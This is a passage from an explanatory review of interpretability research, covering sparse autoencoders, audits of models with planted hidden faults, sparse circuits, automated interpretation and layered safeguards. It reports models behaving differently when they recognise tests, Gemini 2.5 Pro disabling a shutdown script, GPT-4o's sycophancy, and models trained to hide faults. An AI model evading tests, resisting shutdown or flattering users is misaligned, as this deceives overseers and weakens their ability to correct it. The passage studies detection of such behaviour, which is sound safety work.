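Casper's better argument is that several of the missing items required Anthropic to do something useful with an SAE, such as removing a harmful behaviour, at least as well as with other methods. He agreed that the experiments were brilliant and that Anthropic had shown SAEs could help with a useful type of task. But the company had chosen its own examples of editing and had not compared them with any other technique. When a reader asked whether steering Claude counted as a practical task, he replied that he wanted a test that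 fixed a list of edits in advance and then used SAEs to make them.

He also accused Anthropic of overselling the work, and wondered whether "safety washing" was a better explanation for the work than practical safety. As an example of the harm, he cited a policy memo claiming that recent advances had solved the black-box problem. Other readers blamed the memo's writers, since Anthropic's researchers had said openly that much remained to be done. One also defended the paper's focus on scale, because nobody had known whether the technique would work on larger models.

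Later that year, Casper sorted interpretability research into five levels of rigour. From lowest to highest, they are mere assertion, basic science, demonstrations on toy or hand-picked tasks, tools that compete with other methods at something useful, and a net benefit to safety. He put the best recent work, including Golden Gate Claude, on the third level. In his view, only one result had just reached the fourth, and none had reached the fifth. In the fourth-level work, Schut and colleagues extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program, and taught them to strong players, who benefited from them.

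Casper was nevertheless optimistic about SAEs. Nanda had set up a prediction market on whether SAEs or similar methods would beat other techniques at a practical task within a year, and Casper thought its estimate of 63 per cent was too low. On two tasks, he had expected too much of SAEs. In March 2025, a Google DeepMind comparison found that plain probes beat them at detecting harmful intent, and AuditBench later found little use for them in audits.

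### Why real faults may be different

Planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training. Casper and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the response. Sheshadri and colleagues have a similar concern about language models, because fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly interpretable part of a model's representations. A fault that develops over months of varied training could be spread much more widely through the model.

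The planting method also has a large effect on the success rate. Averaged over all tools, the AI investigator succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on models trained on documents and then on rewritten replies, but only 22.2 per cent on models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO, although the 14 behaviours were the same. Nobody knows which kind a model with a real hidden aim would resemble more, or whether it would resemble either.

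Planted faults can also be harder to detect than real ones. Many of the AuditBench models readily disclosed their faults until Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. A model that acquired a fault by accident might describe it when asked, and no tool for examining its internals would be needed.

Another difference is that the investigators know there is something to find. Every AuditBench target has a planted behaviour, so the investigator never has to decide that a model is clean, and it can make ten guesses per run without penalty. The success rates therefore don't measure how often the tools would flag a harmless model. Honesty steering made models confess to faults they didn't have, which suggests that such false alarms would sometimes happen.

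Suppose that one model in 20 has a serious hidden fault, and that an audit catches 58 per cent of these but also flags 20 per cent of harmless models. The 20 per cent figure is invented, because the benchmark doesn't include a false-alarm rate. Out of 1,000 models, 50 have the fault and the audit flags 29 of them, along with 190 of the 950 harmless ones, so only 13 per cent of the flagged models are faulty. Of the 781 models that pass, 21 still have the fault. Passing the audit therefore lowers the chance that a model is faulty from 5 per cent to 2.7 per cent, which is useful but far from enough to clear a model that could do great harm.

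Researchers could measure false alarms by mixing untouched models in with the others and not telling the investigators how many are untouched. But even untouched models have quirks. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their investigator may have found real problems in the original Llama model, and the scoring would have counted those findings as wrong answers.

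## How interpretability researchers have changed their methods and aims

By the end of 2025, two of the largest interpretability teams had changed course in opposite directions. Researchers at OpenAI had started training networks to be easier to understand. Google DeepMind's team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and was choosing problems by how useful solving them would be for safety. Other researchers were using AI systems to do more of the work, and the company Goodfire wanted to use interpretability during training.

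### Networks with few connections

In an ordinary language model, almost every weight is nonzero, so a neuron can affect nearly everything in the next layer. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. They started with a dense network and kept only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step, gradually keeping fewer. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept across many places, which should discourage superposition.

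Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they pruned the model by searching for the smallest set of components that could do the task while everything else stayed frozen at its average activation. At the same task performance, the sparse model's circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted text equally well.

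The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string. Removing the circuits' components severely damaged performance.

Another circuit let the researchers predict a mistake. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and writes two brackets if the average is high enough. With an invented threshold of 0.15, this works as follows:

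simple list: 1 open bracket in 10 tokens = 0.10, so it writes one

nested list: 2 open brackets in 10 tokens = 0.20, so it writes two

long nested list: 2 open brackets in 40 tokens = 0.05, so it writes one, which is wrong

The real model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is a good result by Casper's first test, which is whether a tool helps people predict behaviour on new inputs. But the tasks are tiny, and the researchers chose the three circuits because they looked simple. Interpreting each one by hand took about a day.

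The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. Making a network wider without adding nonzero weights improved both its ability and its interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. In a comment on Gao's announcement, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons.

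One way to avoid the cost is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. When the researchers changed the sparse model's quotation-mark feature and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark, though a second test worked less well. The researchers suggest building bridges for a narrow but important subject such as deception. However, a bridge is in effect an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so anything it fails to translate is still a blind spot.

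Weight-sparse training without a bridge answers the objection about missed behaviour most directly, because researchers read the network itself and not a reconstruction. It can help explain adversarial inputs but doesn't prevent them, as the bracket mistake shows. If the model keeps learning, researchers still have to find its circuits again.

### Small circuits the model doesn't use

A small circuit is helpful only if the model uses it. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) largely reproduced the finding of smaller circuits, although the advantage was weaker on one of three tasks. Drori then showed that pruning can produce a circuit for something the model doesn't do.

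In the original task, the model reads a phrase about a named person and continues with "he" or "she". Drori changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones, which makes no sense in English. Pruning still found a circuit that gave these answers more than 95 per cent of the time, with about 30 components compared with about 10 for the real task. Casper had raised the same worry in 2023 about subnetworks that perform a task inside a random network.

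Another test used phrases such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be "her". The two people in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing whichever pronoun did not match the second name. That shortcut always fails when both people have the same gender. The full model was right 81 per cent of the time in those cases, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut alone. Drori pruned the model 100 times from different starting points, and 77 of the circuits did well on the original examples. Many of those 77 were almost always wrong when both people had the same gender.

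Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. He also set deleted components to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average activations, which he thinks may give more faithful circuits. But in his models, using averages led to circuits of about 100 components just for matching a pronoun to a name. A commenter suggested testing a circuit while switching off random or adversarially chosen parts of the rest of the model, so that the deleted parts can't conveniently cancel out. The sixteenfold figure is best treated as provisional until someone measures circuit size with a stricter method.

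### Checking an automated interpreter

Even a sparse network has tens of thousands of nonzero weights, too many to explain by hand. Casper argued in 2023 that the field's priority should be to automate generating hypotheses, and language models can now do some of this work. But they can also produce plausible explanations that are wrong.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, built a check into the process. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 short programs, each a guess at when the weight matters. For example, a program might return "true" whenever the current word is a verb of speech. The researchers scored each rule with two measurements:

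recovery = share of the weight's effect that returns when the weight is restored only where the rule is true

inverse = share that returns when the weight is restored only where the rule is false

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

Suppose removing a weight raises the model's error by 0.010. Restoring the weight where the rule is true cuts the increase to 0.002, so recovery is 0.8. Restoring it everywhere else cuts the increase only to 0.009, so the inverse is 0.1. The score is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. A rule that was always true would score a perfect 1, so the researchers rejected any rule that was true for more than half of the text.

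They then tested the best rule for each weight on text that the language model had not seen. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed.

| Network | On the text used to write the rule | On new text | Reliably, across ten more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense version of the same model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
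| Pythia 70M, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

When checked only on the original text, about an eighth of Pythia's weights appeared interpretable, 30 times the share that passed the strictest test. Picking the best of 100 guesses makes this kind of error likely, because one of them may fit a particular sample by luck. The sparse models did much better, though most of their nonzero weights still had no reliable explanation. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

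Explanations in ordinary language are harder to check than programs, which anyone can run on new text. The Oxford *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) covers tools that would let people question and edit a model in plain language, but it warns that a model's own account of its reasoning is not a reliable guide to what happens inside it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical online post, similarly argues that models that put activations into words can describe thinking that never happened, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to the explanation.

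Automation helps most with continual learning, because a program can repeat an analysis after each update. It also lets researchers cover more of a network. But the new text in this experiment came from the same source as the old, so passing the test is no evidence that an explanation holds for adversarial inputs. The amount of work also grows quickly. At 100 guesses per weight, a program must score 5 million rules for a network with 50,000 nonzero weights. People still have to check the interpreter as well.

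### Success on safety tasks

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now starts from a safety goal and chooses a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models where success would count as progress towards the goal. It tries the simplest methods first, including black-box ones, and develops complicated tools only when those fail.

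The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, mostly trying to reduce reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. Looking back, its members couldn't say how a somewhat lower error was useful. They learned more from testing SAEs on practical tasks such as detecting harmful intent, where plain probes did better.

Their leading example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0 per cent of the time in the company's existing tests, but this was because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. SAEs did no better than the steering vector. The 8 per cent figure is rough because steering removed only part of the awareness and can have side effects. Still, the original tests had stopped working, and reading and changing the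 model's activations helped to fix them.

The simplest method is sometimes enough to explain a model's behaviour. DeepMind's researchers wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether the problems or the shutdown took priority. Once they stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied.

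Researchers can use this approach to find out how much gaps in a dictionary or drifting features matter for a particular use, because a proxy task can include jailbreaks or an updated model. It doesn't fix either problem, and it helps less with behaviour that nobody has thought to test. The team also warns that a proxy can become a target in itself. A lie detector that recognises only open admissions of lying could score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

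Another drawback is that the team may drop ideas that take longer to show results. It tries to learn within two weeks whether a new direction is working, and abandons it if there are no promising signs. Lindsey, by contrast, told the DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check, but not particularly helpful while he is still exploring.

### The argument for studying representations

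Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) had already gone further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that researchers should study them from the top down, just as meteorologists predict storms without tracking every molecule.

Their main argument is that compressing an advanced model into an explanation a person can hold in mind could keep the main patterns but would lose the rare exceptions, which are often where the danger lies. The model's weights take up terabytes, while the explanation might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, about a billion times smaller.

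Hendrycks and Hiscott also called the returns on a decade of interpretability work "roughly nonexistent" and wanted the field to receive fewer resources. In one 2023 study, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding components of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that were involved in a single task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components explained less of the model's performance.

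Hendrycks and his colleagues prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to monitor or change a model. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he is comparing mechanistic interpretability with his own work. They report using representation engineering to make models more honest and more resistant to adversarial attacks.

The compression argument is a serious objection to using interpretability to clear a whole model for release. It is a much weaker objection to explaining one behaviour, since nine connections were enough to explain how a model handled quotation marks. It also applies to representation engineering, because a single direction for honesty is an even shorter description than a circuit and can also miss exceptions. Researchers who work from the top down have to choose concepts in advance, and the directions for those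 concepts may move as a model learns. In practice the disagreement has narrowed, because DeepMind's pragmatic team now also relies heavily on probes and steering vectors.

### Defences of full understanding

Potts answered several kinds of sceptic in August 2025. He argued that networks are not too complex to understand, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He said they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. He also disputed the claim that interpretability never improves models, pointing out that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another family of language models.

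Potts conceded much more on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or fix the problem. Potts said he still had no success story. He said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely mainly on adversarial tests of its behaviour for now and invest in interpretability for the longer term. The work on Sonnet 4.5 is closer to a success story, though it too needed only a direction, not an explanation of a mechanism.

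Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse networks, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He rejected claims that it was dead, citing circuits that were becoming simpler and more rigorously tested. He argued that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really happening. Drori's results suggest that those tests may have been less rigorous than they seemed.

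Others defended research driven by curiosity. In *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) replied to Nanda by comparing the transformation in interpretability to that of Venetian glassmaking in the seventeenth century. A commenter on the DeepMind post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their discoveries would change the world. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that if researchers judge interpretability against black-box methods that use few resources, the work that survives will be whatever improved a score, even if nobody understands the model better.

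The DeepMind team agrees that part of the field should pursue basic science. But it thinks too many researchers already do so out of curiosity, and that very capable AI may arrive too soon for slow projects to be useful. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a middle position, arguing that each camp is right about something important but misses something. Much of this disagreement is about how much time researchers have. Full understanding would be the only complete answer to the objection about missed behaviour, so it would be very valuable if researchers could reach it before they need it. Even then, they would have to update it as the model learned.

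### Shaping what a model learns

Goodfire develops interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they are useful. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using them to control what a model learns from each example. For example, a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate slang learns both the maths and the slang. Goodfire wants to let developers keep only one of them.

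To see what an example would teach, the company breaks the training update down by SAE latent:

effect on latent i = average over tokens of fᵢ (dᵢ · g)

Here fᵢ is how active the latent is, dᵢ is its direction, and g is the gradient, which describes how training would change the activations. If the effect on a latent labelled "pirate speech" is large, the developer can see that the model is learning the slang too. Simply removing that direction from the update fails, because the model learns to represent the slang another way. Goodfire says it has algorithms that avoid this.

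The proposal must address the problem of training a model against its own monitor. In its work on hallucinations, Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model and used the probe's output as a reward. The model being trained can't change the copy's activations directly, so it can affect the reward only through the text it writes. Goodfire reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. These are the company's own results. Hallucinations are also easier to check than a hidden aim, because someone can look up the facts.

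Goodfire also suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. This helps only if the two sets have different weaknesses. Two tools that read the same activations may both miss a behaviour once training has changed how the model represents it.

If the method worked, it would be the most direct response to continual learning, because a developer could control what each update taught a deployed model. But a developer can't discard a lesson that no latent represents. The meanings of components can also drift during training, which Goodfire itself lists as perhaps the hardest problem.

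### When safeguards fail together

In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Nanda favoured the "Swiss cheese" model from accident prevention, in which every safeguard has gaps and an accident happens only when the gaps line up. He had once thought interpretability had a low chance of being an "incredibly big deal", but now thought it had a high chance of being a "medium big deal".

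How much a second safeguard adds depends on whether it misses the same cases as the first. Suppose each of two safeguards misses 10 per cent of dangerous cases. If their mistakes are independent, both miss

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1 per cent

Now suppose that in 8 per cent of cases the model recognises that it is being tested, and both safeguards miss the danger as a result. In the other 92 per cent, each misses about 2.2 per cent, so each still misses 10 per cent overall. Both then miss

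0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022² ≈ 0.08, or 8 per cent

A third safeguard with the same weakness would leave the figure at about 8 per cent. Wiblin suggested to Nanda that a model's awareness of being tested might be such a shared weakness, making both its activations and its written reasoning less reliable as evidence. Subtracting a steering vector, as Lindsey's team did, addresses the shared cause directly, which can help more than adding another safeguard.

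Safeguards can share other weaknesses. Two detectors trained on the same examples may learn the same spurious correlation. Updating a model's weights can make every probe and dictionary for that model outdated at once, but it doesn't affect a separate classifier that reads only the text. Interpretability therefore adds most when its mistakes differ from those of the other methods. The DeepMind team lists such "decorrelated evidence" among the field's particular strengths, and Anthropic's pairing of a probe with a separate classifier is an example.

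Layering safeguards also produces more false alarms if any one of them can block a conversation. If three safeguards each wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless conversations, independently of one another, the system blocks about 3 per cent of them. Requiring all three to agree would almost eliminate false alarms, but if each safeguard independently misses 10 per cent of dangerous cases, the system would miss 27 per cent. To choose between these arrangements, a developer needs to run all the safeguards on the same planted faults and record which faults each one misses, because their separate success rates aren't enough to work out how often they miss the same ones.
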